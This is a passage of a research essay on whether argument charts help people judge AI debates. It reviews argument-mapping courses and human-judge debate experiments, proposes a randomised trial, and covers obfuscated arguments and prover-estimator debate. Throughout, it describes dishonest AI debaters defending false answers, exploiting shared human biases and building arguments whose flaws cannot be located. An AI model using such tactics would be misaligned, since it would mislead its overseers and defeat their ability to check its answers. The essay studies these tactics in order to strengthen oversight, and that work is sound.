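| Diablo Canyon | 5,862 | 489 hours | 8,000 hours |

The five-minute figure is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. In 2019, the OpenAI team wanted judges to read a debate and decide within ten minutes. Even at one minute per entry, making ten entries would take all of that time and leave none for reading.

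The French figure of 100 is low. Leclerc and colleagues found that the list could easily exceed it even in simple cases, because the police now routinely collect phone records, camera footage and DNA as well as statements. French prosecutors sent about 607,000 criminal cases to court without a negotiated procedure in 2019. Eight hours of charting for each would occupy about 3,000 people full-time. French court judges already have targets for how quickly they settle cases, so the researchers understandably call routine charting impractical.

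Besides the work of drawing charts, people have to spend time learning the method, but only once. Palmer's students had nine hours of classes on analysing facts, and charts were one of three methods covered in the last three hours. A judge who will decide hundreds of AI debates could easily spend that long on training, but somebody recruited to judge a single debate probably couldn't.

Reading a chart can be much quicker than drawing one. The top level of the Lambert chart had nine decisive facts, and the magistrates understood it well enough to dispute which facts were chosen and how they were worded. But large charts can also take a long time to read. The defence's estimate of two years in the Ongwen case was for reading alone, and the Diablo Canyon map is too large to display on one screen. The Society Library therefore turns its maps into shorter reports or decision guides for people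 such as city councillors. These save readers time, but readers have to trust whoever decided what to leave out.

Joyce argues that critics look for the benefits of maps in the wrong people, because those who are already arguing rarely want help, but somebody who has to decide between them may. *Response to Leverage's research report on “argument mapping”* makes a similar point about a report by the research organisation Leverage on whether mapping helps groups agree. Even if the two sides never agree, a neutral decision-maker could use a map to check whether one side ever answered a particular objection. The judge of an AI debate is in the same position. These are reasons to test maps with such people, not test results, and they are strongest if somebody else pays for the maps to be drawn.

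### Charting only the disputed part

Defenders of the method respond to these figures by saying that nobody needs to chart a whole case. Roberts and Aitken think it can be enough to chart the difficult part, and Palmer has students separate the facts genuinely in dispute from the rest. A chart of one difficult question might have ten or twenty entries and take an hour or two.

The French study partly supports them. When the magistrates objected to charting the victim's injury, they were asking for a chart of the disputed part. The most useful discovery in the Caro case also came from a very small part of the file:

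1. Caro entered the room to close a window.
2. Closing the window would take about 25 seconds.
3. The summary of the recordings says she was inside for two minutes.
4. The detailed log of the recordings indicates 18 seconds.

Someone could write this in twenty minutes at the assumed rate. It shows that 3 is unreliable and removes a reason to disbelieve 1, but it doesn't settle the case, because a person can also pick up a watch in 18 seconds.

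In the Lambert case, a small chart would have been less useful. The disputed question was whether he was in the flat, and the only direct evidence was an accusation and a denial. A chart with those two entries would be quick to draw, but a court judge would learn nothing new from it. To decide between them, the judge would have to consider the victim's drug use, the wet floor, the missing knife and the green car, and adding these to the chart would make it cover most of the file again. Something similar happened when Schum and Kadane charted the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti. Leclerc and colleagues note that charting even part of the evidence is still demanding.

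It is also hard to know in advance which part to chart. Goodwin points out that Wigmore's method tends to produce charts much larger than anyone needs to reach a sound decision in a reasonable time, and that Wigmore gave no rules for what to leave out. In the Caro case, somebody had to compare the log with the summary to learn that the time in the room was worth charting. A person who had accepted the two minutes as agreed would have left that time off the chart.

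The judge of an AI debate has some help with this, because each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point. If one debater had relied on the two-minute summary, a capable opponent would probably have produced the log. The judge could then start with the four entries above and add others only when a reply depended on them. This should work better for disputes about a single checkable fact, such as the time in the room, than for disputes about whom to believe.

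## What experiments show about map readers and debate judges

The law teachers and the French study left open whether charts lead to better verdicts. Experiments have come closer to an answer by measuring either how well students reason after a course in argument mapping or how often people pick the right answer after an AI debate. Nobody appears to have tested debate judges who use charts, so what follows about them is partly inference.

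### What students gain from mapping courses

Much of the evidence on mapping courses comes from the University of Melbourne. In a master's thesis there, Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, pooled 52 studies of university students who took a multiple-choice test of critical thinking at the start of a course and again later. The tests had different scales, so she divided each gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely students' scores vary. She also converted every result to the gain from a single semester:

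| What the students took | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary courses, with no special teaching in critical thinking | 0.12 |
| Critical-thinking courses in philosophy, without mapping | 0.34 |
| The same kind of course, with some mapping | 0.68 |
| The same kind of course, with a lot of mapping practice | 0.78 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.7 moves a student from the middle of the class to above about 76% of the class's original scores. A gain of 0.34 moves the same student above about 63%.

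The thesis supervisor, Tim van Gelder, kept collecting studies. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) covers 26 studies of mapping courses, with an average gain of about 0.7. The 15 most intensive courses averaged 0.85.

These are all before-and-after gains, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with maps. Students might do better on a second test because they remember the first, or because they have spent another few months at university. Van Gelder allows for the extra months by subtracting about 0.11, the typical gain from a semester of ordinary study. He also points out that other critical-thinking courses average about 0.34, but those courses had different students and teachers, and often used different tests. A mapping course may also have a keener teacher or set more homework.

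Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with maps or a similar course without them. Teachers feel sure they see the benefit in class, but he noted that doctors once felt equally sure about bleeding their patients. His own team developed mapping software and taught some of the courses in the collection, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

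Van der Brugge (2018) concludes in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* that most critical thinking tests fall short of the usual standards for psychological tests. Even when a test measures something reliably, it isn't clear how much that differs from intelligence or careful reading.

### The Princeton seminar

The best single study, *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), has a comparison group and a better test. It followed 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers, and compared them with 56 other first-year students. The researchers mainly sought comparison students who had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place, so the two groups probably had similar interests.

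Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the others answered about 0.5 more. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and low scorers tend to improve more. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage to about 1.5 questions.

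The researchers also had someone grade essays without knowing who wrote them. The 15 from seminar students were better organised and more accurate than 44 from students in a large lecture course, and 81% of the seminar essays scored above the lecture course's average.

This is good evidence that the seminar worked, but weaker evidence that the maps did. The students spent three hours a week in class, where three instructors helped small groups, and another five and a half hours on problem sets. They received detailed comments every week. The comparison students had no special training in argument analysis. As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't separate the effect of drawing maps from the effect of so much practice and feedback. A seminar where students analyzed the same philosophy papers in numbered sentences instead of maps might have worked just as well.

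The size of the gain also depends on the test. In other mapping courses that Cullen and colleagues cite, students took both the LSAT questions and the test used in most of the Melbourne studies, and they gained only about a third as much on the LSAT questions. The Princeton result is unusually good by that standard, and it came from students at a very selective university.

### Drawing maps and reading one

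Students in the seminar spent three hours a week in class and five and a half at home, or about 100 hours over 12 weeks. The LSAT questions were ordinary text without maps, so the seminar tested whether people who have drawn many maps reason better without one. A person who receives a finished chart beside a debate transcript is in almost the opposite situation, because they have a map but may never have drawn one.

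The courses are better evidence for training judges than for giving them charts. An organisation that employs the same people to judge hundreds of debates could reasonably send them on such a course, which might help even if they never drew a chart at work. The courses offer little guidance for someone who will judge only one debate. They may even be a reason not to ask that person to draw a chart, since van Gelder reports that mapping the argument in a short text can be surprisingly difficult, even for philosophers.

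To learn whether a finished map helps, researchers have to give some people a map and others the same argument in prose. The psychologists Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart have compared map readers with text readers. A map that helped people remember an argument would be useful to a judge who has to keep forty claims in mind, though remembering the argument wouldn't be enough to reach a correct verdict.

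Cullen and colleagues described a closer test that was under way in 2018. Newcomers learn to analyse arguments from examples in either prose or diagrams. They then read short texts, each accompanied by either a diagram or a matching description in words, and answer questions about the structure of each argument. Because both groups get the same information, any difference comes from the layout. The test would show whether a map helps people follow an argument, but not whether they could tell a sound argument from a misleading one, because nobody in the experiment is trying to mislead them.

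### How often people judge AI debates correctly

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports the most recent experiments with human judges and analyses 507 of their judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In one debate, the first debater correctly says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other says that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because supersonic travel didn't seem viable. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. They were told not to look anything up.

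The main result comes from 92 of these people, of whom 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before reading and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four made a new one.

Another 80 people judged consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The system argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The judges' accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 switched from a right answer to a wrong one, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less among the people who read debates, from 58 to 68, although they had more reason to become confident.

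The 16-point gain is encouraging, but the participants' starting point was unusual. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote each false statement to fit such a belief. Eleven of the 15 additional correct answers came from the 45 people who started with the false belief, and only 44% of that group were right even after the debate.

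The final figure of 57.6% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it isn't clearly better than chance. It is about nine points higher than the final figure for consultancy, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The gains differ more clearly than the final figures, but the people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more mistakes to correct.

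In two of the other experiments, people read a debate before discussing it in a group. Their accuracy rose after reading from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither rise was statistically clear. The three gains average about ten points, which is probably a better guide to how much a debate of this kind helps a typical reader.

The debates in the study were at most 600 words long, so a judge was unlikely to lose track of an objection. The questions were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning had many steps. A chart would have been of little use in these debates, so we can't use their results to estimate how much one would help in longer debates.

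*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* covers COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. Judges with differing beliefs about the disease were right about factual claims 70.1% of the time with debate. Language models that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs did better, at 78.5%.

### Older experiments with hidden texts

Two older experiments reported much higher accuracy, probably because the debaters could show the judge evidence from a text. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal.

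*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no clear advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found an advantage with AI debaters selected for persuasive arguments. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The researchers had trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations, so these judges weren't typical members of the public.

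| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | About 1,000 words on average |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | About 1,000 words on average |
| Khan and colleagues | AI systems | 88% | 78% | At most 900 words |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | At most 600 words |

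A judge who knows nothing about a story can learn a lot from one genuine quotation. In the 2026 experiments, however, the debaters had no verified quotations to offer, and many judges had to give up something they already believed. Because of these differences, the table does not show that debate has become less useful since 2024.

None of these debates was long, and none of the experiments compared judges with and without a visual aid. The closest thing to a chart was a side panel in Michael and colleagues' software. It listed the debaters' quotations in the order they appeared in the story, to help judges see how the quotations fitted together in longer debates. Every judge had the panel, so nobody knows whether it helped.

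### Which mistakes a chart could prevent

Michael and colleagues also went through the debates that judges got wrong and recorded the reasons, often more than one for the same debate. This is the most useful evidence available on how much a chart might achieve:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts | Could a chart help? |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% | No, unless it prompted the judge to ask for more |
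| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | Yes |
| The dishonest debater exploited a false intuition | 29% | Perhaps, if the intuition appeared as an entry |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | Perhaps, by showing that a claim had no reply yet |
| The honest debater didn't answer the other side | 21% | Partly, by showing the gap |
| The debate was hard to follow even for an attentive judge | 4% | Yes |

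The percentages are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so each represents only a small number of cases. Judges missed a clear argument in about nine debates and found the debate itself confusing in one. If a chart had corrected all nine verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. A chart could not have raised accuracy further by preventing missed arguments, and might have raised it less, because judges can also overlook a box on a chart.

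The limit would probably be higher for long debates, such as the free-text ones of 2019, because judges can overlook more in them. But a chart wouldn't solve missing evidence, the most common problem in the table.

### When a single objection is enough

Another study suggests that the judge might not need most of a long exchange. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one language model proposed and defended an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct.

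In three of the five pairs of models tested, judges did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Its verdicts in those pairs were no more accurate than the judge's own, and the judges tended to summarise what it wrote instead of checking it. In one of these pairs, when judges reached the right verdict, they had done their own checking 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one.

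*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their own research, gives two examples that show the difference. In one, the task was to build a tree (points joined by branches) whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program rejected a number only if it was smaller than the number of points. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is higher than that. With three points, for example, the total is at least 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the two points below the top counts as 1. The program would therefore accept the impossible total 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. Without the critic, it had rerun the examples supplied with the task and found nothing wrong.

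In the second example, a program gave correct results except when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks and recorded in the row for zero that the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such special case, and the judge confidently dismissed a correct objection.

The same could easily happen with a chart. A judge can put the critic's objection in one box and the proposer's reply in another, draw a line between them, and feel the matter is settled without having looked at the program.

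Elasky and colleagues also removed all the speeches after the critic's first message. In the three pairs where the critic had helped, judges did about as well without those speeches and gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For such tasks, reading the answer and the first objection and then checking the objection would make more sense than charting five more rounds of argument.

This may not hold for every long debate. The judges were models that could see the complete program or puzzle. Neither debater was told to defend a falsehood, whereas many debate experiments require one debater to do so. If the first objection is misleading, as Bob's was in the ice debate, the judge needs the reply. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether later speeches are useful for training. Still, a judge could sensibly begin with the first serious objection to each answer and read further only if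 checking it doesn't settle the question.

### A trial with judges of AI debates

The mapping courses and the debate experiments together make it plausible that charts would help people follow long debates. They don't show that charts would help people decide correctly. A reasonably simple trial could test this by assigning judges at random to four groups:

| Group | What the judge receives | What the group shows |
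|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The transcript alone | How well people judge unaided |
| Summary | The transcript and a machine-written summary | Whether a shorter version in prose is enough |
| Machine chart | The transcript and a machine-drawn chart | Whether the layout of a chart adds anything |
| Own chart | The transcript and a blank chart to fill in | Whether drawing a chart helps more than reading one |

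The summary and the machine chart should contain exactly the same claims and objections, as in Cullen and colleagues' comparison of diagrams and prose. Otherwise, the chart might do better only because it included an extra objection. The model that produces them shouldn't be given the right answer.

The debates need to be on questions with known answers, with one debater defending a false answer. They also need to be long, perhaps 5,000 words, which takes most people about 20 minutes to read. A small pilot should check that unaided judges lose track of objections in these debates. If they don't, the trial can't show whether charts fix that problem. The trial should include many different debates, perhaps 100, with each appearing equally often in all four groups, so that the result doesn't depend on a few odd questions.

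Each person should judge only one debate, as in the 2026 experiments, so that nobody applies what they learned in one debate to another. Everyone should first practise for half an hour, the last group by drawing charts and the others by judging with whatever they will receive. If only the people drawing charts practised, any better result they had might come from the practice rather than the charts. Cullen and colleagues had the same problem with their seminar.

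Using language models as judges would be cheaper, but the results could easily be wrong about people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found that debate helped people, while many model judges did no better, or did worse. One model fell from 85% correct to 79% after reading debates, though the drop wasn't statistically clear. Models also don't get tired partway through a long document, as people can.

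The trial should measure at least three things:

- **Accuracy** is the share of judges who choose the right answer.
- **Calibration** is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Each judge states a probability for the chosen answer, and the researchers square the difference between the probability given to the right answer and 1. A judge who is 90% sure and right scores 0.01, one who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, and one who can't decide scores 0.25. Lower is better.
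- **Minutes** run from opening the transcript to giving the verdict, including any time spent drawing.

Calibration deserves as much attention as accuracy, because people in the consultancy experiment became much more confident without becoming more accurate. A neat chart could have the same effect. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from a model's suggestions for checking its answers, so nobody should assume that an aid is harmless. The researchers could also measure how well each judge followed the debate by asking them to name an objection that nobody answered.

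### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose that unaided judges are right 57.6% of the time, as in the 2026 debate experiment, and that a chart raises this to 67.6%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. They also usually want 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. The number of judges in each group is then:

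(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.576 × 0.424 + 0.676 × 0.324) ÷ 0.10²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much verdicts vary by chance in the two groups, and 0.10 is the rise the researchers hope to detect. The result is about 364 judges per group. A slightly different version of the formula gives 367, so about 365 per group is reasonable, or 1,460 judges in four groups.

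The number depends heavily on how much the chart helps:

| Accuracy with a chart | Rise from 57.6% | Judges needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 62.6% | 5 points | About 1,500 |
| 67.6% | 10 points | About 365 |
| 72.6% | 15 points | About 155 |
| 77.6% | 20 points | About 80 |

A trial with two groups of 92, the size of the group in the main debate experiment, could reliably detect only a rise of about 19 points or more, which is larger than the rise debate itself achieved. A small trial that found no benefit from charts would therefore be very weak evidence that they don't help.

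The figure of 365 judges per group is for one planned comparison, such as the machine chart against the transcript alone. If the researchers want to compare all three aids with the transcript and keep the overall risk of a false result at 5%, they need about 485 per group. They also have to recruit extra people, because some will be excluded. The 2026 experiments kept 507 of about 690 participants. The rest failed an attention check, finished too quickly or were removed to keep the groups balanced. At that rate, 1,460 usable verdicts (365 in each of four groups) would require about 2,000 recruits. If each spent an average of 45 minutes at £17 an hour, close to what the debate readers earned in 2026, their pay would total about £25,000, which is a lot for a student project but not for a research institute.

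The starting figure of 57.6% comes from short debates, so the pilot's figure should replace it. If unaided judges do no better than chance on long debates, detecting a ten-point rise would require slightly more judges. If they are right 84% of the time, detecting the same rise would require only about 150 judges in each group, though a rise that large would be much less likely.

### Comparing a chart with more judges

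Even if a chart improves accuracy, adding more judges may be a better use of the time. Suppose that reading a debate takes 20 minutes and charting it takes an hour. Three people could read the debate and vote in the same total time that one person spends on a chart. If each is right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 61% of the time. A judge whose chart raises accuracy by only two or three points would do no better than the majority vote.

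The 2026 experiments suggest that such votes work. The researchers formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, and giving more weight to more confident people raised this to 65.3%. Discussion was less useful. People who talked for a few minutes after reading were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

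A chart that brought one judge to 67.6% would be much harder to match. A majority vote would need nine independent readers to do as well, for a total of three hours of reading. In practice it might need more, because people who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake, and extra votes don't correct a mistake that most of the readers share. Shared mistakes are especially likely with trained AI debaters, which may learn to exploit the biases people have in common, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* warns.

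The trial can make this comparison without recruiting more judges. The researchers would record how long each verdict took, group judges who read only the transcript so that each group's total time matches that of one judge who draws a chart, and count each group's votes. If the groups' votes are more accurate than the verdicts of single judges who draw charts, the money for charts should go to more readers. If judges do as well with a machine-made chart as with their own, in a third of the time, there is little reason to ask them to draw one.

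## Arguments that do not divide into checkable parts

Better charts and extra readers help only with mistakes that somebody can find. Charting requires an argument that allows decomposition, meaning that it divides into parts a person can judge separately, and somebody who can say which part is wrong. The ice debate met both conditions, because the judge could put each of Bob's claims in its own entry and Alice knew which one was false. Some arguments, including some good ones, fail one or both conditions.

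### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was playing both debaters and believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure:

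1. If a fluid stays at the same height and loses no energy, its pressure is lower where it flows faster.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. The water from that pipe therefore squirts further.

Barnes was fairly sure the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. A judge might still have sided with the honest debater, because the perpetual motion argument is simpler. But the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, whereas the format was meant to let a non-expert decide a single small claim.

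This argument has only four steps, so an expert could probably have sorted it out with more time. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described large arguments of this kind, called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that a few bad steps are responsible, but there are so many steps that no simple search is likely to find a bad one.

Barnes and Christiano's first example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The honest debater can show that it isn't prime with a test that doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the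 dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because finding factors is obviously much harder than checking the proof. But they could construct less obvious examples for every physics question they had been studying.

An argument that does not divide into checkable parts is simple to build in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater chooses another claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one of them is false.

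Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano charted some honest arguments about the physics questions, and had about 30 entries before they were halfway through. To side with the honest debater on a single entry, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it. An honest argument can therefore look much like a dishonest one to the judge. Each is long, one debater thinks it probably contains no mistake, the other thinks it probably does, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

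### Why a perfect chart doesn't help

Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps, and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The debaters could instead narrow the argument down, with the honest one repeatedly choosing the half that contains the flaw. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can reach it in ten choices, but one who guesses each time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. The 2018 prime-counting game takes about thirty splits, so a debater who guessed would find the error about once in a billion games.

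A dishonest debater can force guessing even in a counting game. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate large ones. If the dishonest debater's total is 8 too high, the claim for each half can be about 4 too high, too small an error for a rough estimate to reveal. Each blind choice of a half then leaves behind about half of the remaining error. By the time the range is small enough to count, the claim about it is probably correct.

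Suppose the judge has a chart of the 1,000-step argument with every entry accurately worded and every line in the right place. The random check still has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and the guessing debater's chance is still 1 in 1,024. The chart shows what each step supports but not which step is false, and all 1,000 look equally plausible.

The chart can still show how many steps would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed, which makes a large difference to a random check:

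| Wrong steps needed to defeat the conclusion, out of 1,000 | Chance that 20 random checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 250 | 99.7% |

Barnes and Christiano think people can trust an argument from a debate only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that many flaws would be needed to make it fail. They also believe that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

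### When every entry is true

A judge can also check every entry, find them all true and still reach the wrong answer, as with the misleading frameworks of 2019. An invented example with two hospitals shows how this can happen:

| Patients who survive | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 873 of 900 (97%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Severe cases | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All cases | 923 of 1,000 (92%) | 638 of 1,000 (64%) |

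A debater argues that a patient should choose North hospital over South. The chart's entries are that 92% of North's patients survive, that 64% of South's do, and that both hospitals keep accurate records. All three are true, but South has a higher survival rate for both mild and severe cases. Its overall rate is lower only because far more of its patients are severely ill, which the debater's figures don't take into account.

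All the entries are true, so the judge has none to cross out. The fault is in the step from the entries to the conclusion, which assumes that the two hospitals treat equally sick patients. A judge who asks how the entries could be true and the conclusion false may notice this, but only after thinking of how severe the cases are.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with misleading implications by adding a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in it. An honest debater who can't find a false claim can then dispute what the claims imply together. On a chart, this would be an entry such as "If these figures are correct, North is the better choice". It would work well here because the honest debater can explain the problem in a sentence. In that respect, a misleading frame is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument. But if the entry covers two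 hundred other entries, the judge again has to assess the whole argument at once.

### Ideas too large for one entry

Chart entries must be short, but some things are too large to describe precisely in a sentence or even a page. Suppose an AI system gets a large company's closing accounts for the year wrong. The debaters agree on the opening accounts and the list of transactions. The system describes the accounts at the end of June as "in good order" and divides its argument into one claim about each half of the year.

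The June accounts contain ten million figures, so an enormous number of different versions fit this description. Some versions follow correctly from the opening accounts, and others lead correctly to the false closing accounts, but none does both. If the honest debater attacks either half, the dishonest debater can choose a version that makes that half correct.

At this stage the honest debater can still find a half to attack. Working forwards from the opening accounts gives one exact June ledger, and working backwards from the closing accounts gives another. The two must differ in at least one figure, so the honest debater can ask for that figure and attack whichever half it contradicts. But if the next round is about April to June, with only a vague description at each end, the honest debater has no exact accounts to start from. Barnes and colleagues use a more abstract version of this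 example to explain why they introduced cross-examination, which makes the dishonest debater answer without knowing which part is under attack.

They expect the difficulty to be common, because a small piece separated from an argument usually loses the context that made its words precise. The judge could resolve the ambiguity in "displacement" by writing one entry for each of its two meanings, but this is impossible when the possible meanings are ledgers.

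Expert knowledge causes a similar problem. A physicist may be 90% sure of an answer after years of working on related questions. To convince a non-expert step by step, the physicist has to do without the concepts that made the answer easy to see, and the argument becomes much longer. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check. The entries on a chart may therefore have little to do with why the expert believes the conclusion, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in them.

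### Evidence that people judge as a whole

Legal scholars object more generally that pieces of evidence change each other's meaning. Tillers raised this objection in 1983, in his revision of Wigmore's treatise on evidence. He doubted that any chain of inference is completely independent of the others, and thought that one chain can work backwards and change how people understand another.

In one of Tillers's examples, a customer sues a supermarket after a fall, and the question is whether the floor was wet. One chain of reasoning starts from the fact that the shop was warm and depends on a belief about how warmth affects wet floors. Another starts from ten earlier falls at the same spot, when there was water on the floor. Those falls also happened on warm days, so they are evidence about that belief. Tillers imagines somebody giving the first chain less weight as a result. The second chain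 clearly affects the first, though it isn't obvious that the first should get less weight.

A chart could include that connection if somebody noticed it. But twenty propositions form 190 pairs, and the 300 propositions of a fairly full Wigmore chart form 44,850. Tillers thought there were too many possible connections for any method to describe them all. He also worried that people might undervalue a good inference after trying to write down its premises.

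His second example is harder to chart. In a libel case, the jury has to decide what the defendant said, how he said it and why. Each piece of evidence changes their impression of him, and that impression changes how they interpret the earlier evidence, even whether they think he sneered or smiled. On a chart, the evidence and the impression would support each other in a circle, which programs that check charts report as an error.

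Psychologists have found that jurors reason somewhat like this. In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) proposed that jurors first turn the evidence into a story and then look for the verdict that fits it best. They tested this with people from jury pools who each decided a case alone. In a later law review article, they called the story an "intermediate summary" and said that the final decision rests on it and not on the original evidence.

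OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes two of their other experiments. In one, people who chose a verdict remembered more of the statements that belonged to the matching story. They also falsely remembered more statements that followed from the story but that nobody had made. In the other, the researchers changed the order of the evidence. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of its story and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% of people voted guilty, the highest figure for any arrangement.

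The effect of order may be weaker in general. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) reports on more recent experiments in which the order of the evidence didn't drive the verdict, which surprised its author. Pennington and Hastie also found that people who judged a case once, at the end, relied on stories, while people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted their opinion step by step. A judge who marks every entry on a chart is closer to the second group, so charting might change how judges reason as well as record it. It is unknown whether that makes their verdicts better.

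Supporters of charts can reply that stories are a good reason to draw a chart, because a judge can then go through a story event by event and look for the evidence for each. This is especially useful against false memories, because every entry on a debate chart has a turn number, and the judge won't find one for a statement that nobody made. In the Caro case, charting exposed the guesses in the story about the maid's phone.

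Tillers considered a similar reply, that people should be as systematic as they can even if analysis has limits. He called it powerful but doubted that it was enough, since reading all the testimony attentively and in order is systematic too. He advised going back and forth, using the pieces of evidence to correct the story and the story to make sense of the pieces. This seems right for AI debates as well. A debater can supply the judge with a story, and a chart is a good way to test it. But a chart can't show which of two stories makes better sense of everything, and it may have no entry for an event that should have left evidence but didn't.

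### Making the other side estimate

Theorists have concentrated on obfuscated arguments. In the usual form of debate, an argument stands unless the opponent can find the flaw in it, so an argument that confuses everybody wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find something. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her subclaims is to be true, and it is up to Alice to show that his estimates are wrong:

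1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces an answer to each subclaim, and these together imply an answer to the question. If that answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them.
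5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains. Alice gains points if Bob's estimate was off in the direction she predicted.

Suppose Alice presents the argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, and neither she nor Bob knows where the flaw is. She divides it into ten groups of 100. Bob says that exactly one group is bad and that each has a 90% chance of being sound. This is consistent with his view that the whole argument fails. Alice picks a group and divides it into ten parts, and Bob gives each part a 99% chance of being sound. After one more round they reach a single step, which Bob thinks is 99.9% likely to be correct.

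If Alice says that this estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 of a point when the step is correct, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 of a point when the step is wrong. On average she gains nothing, so the confusion no longer helps her, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

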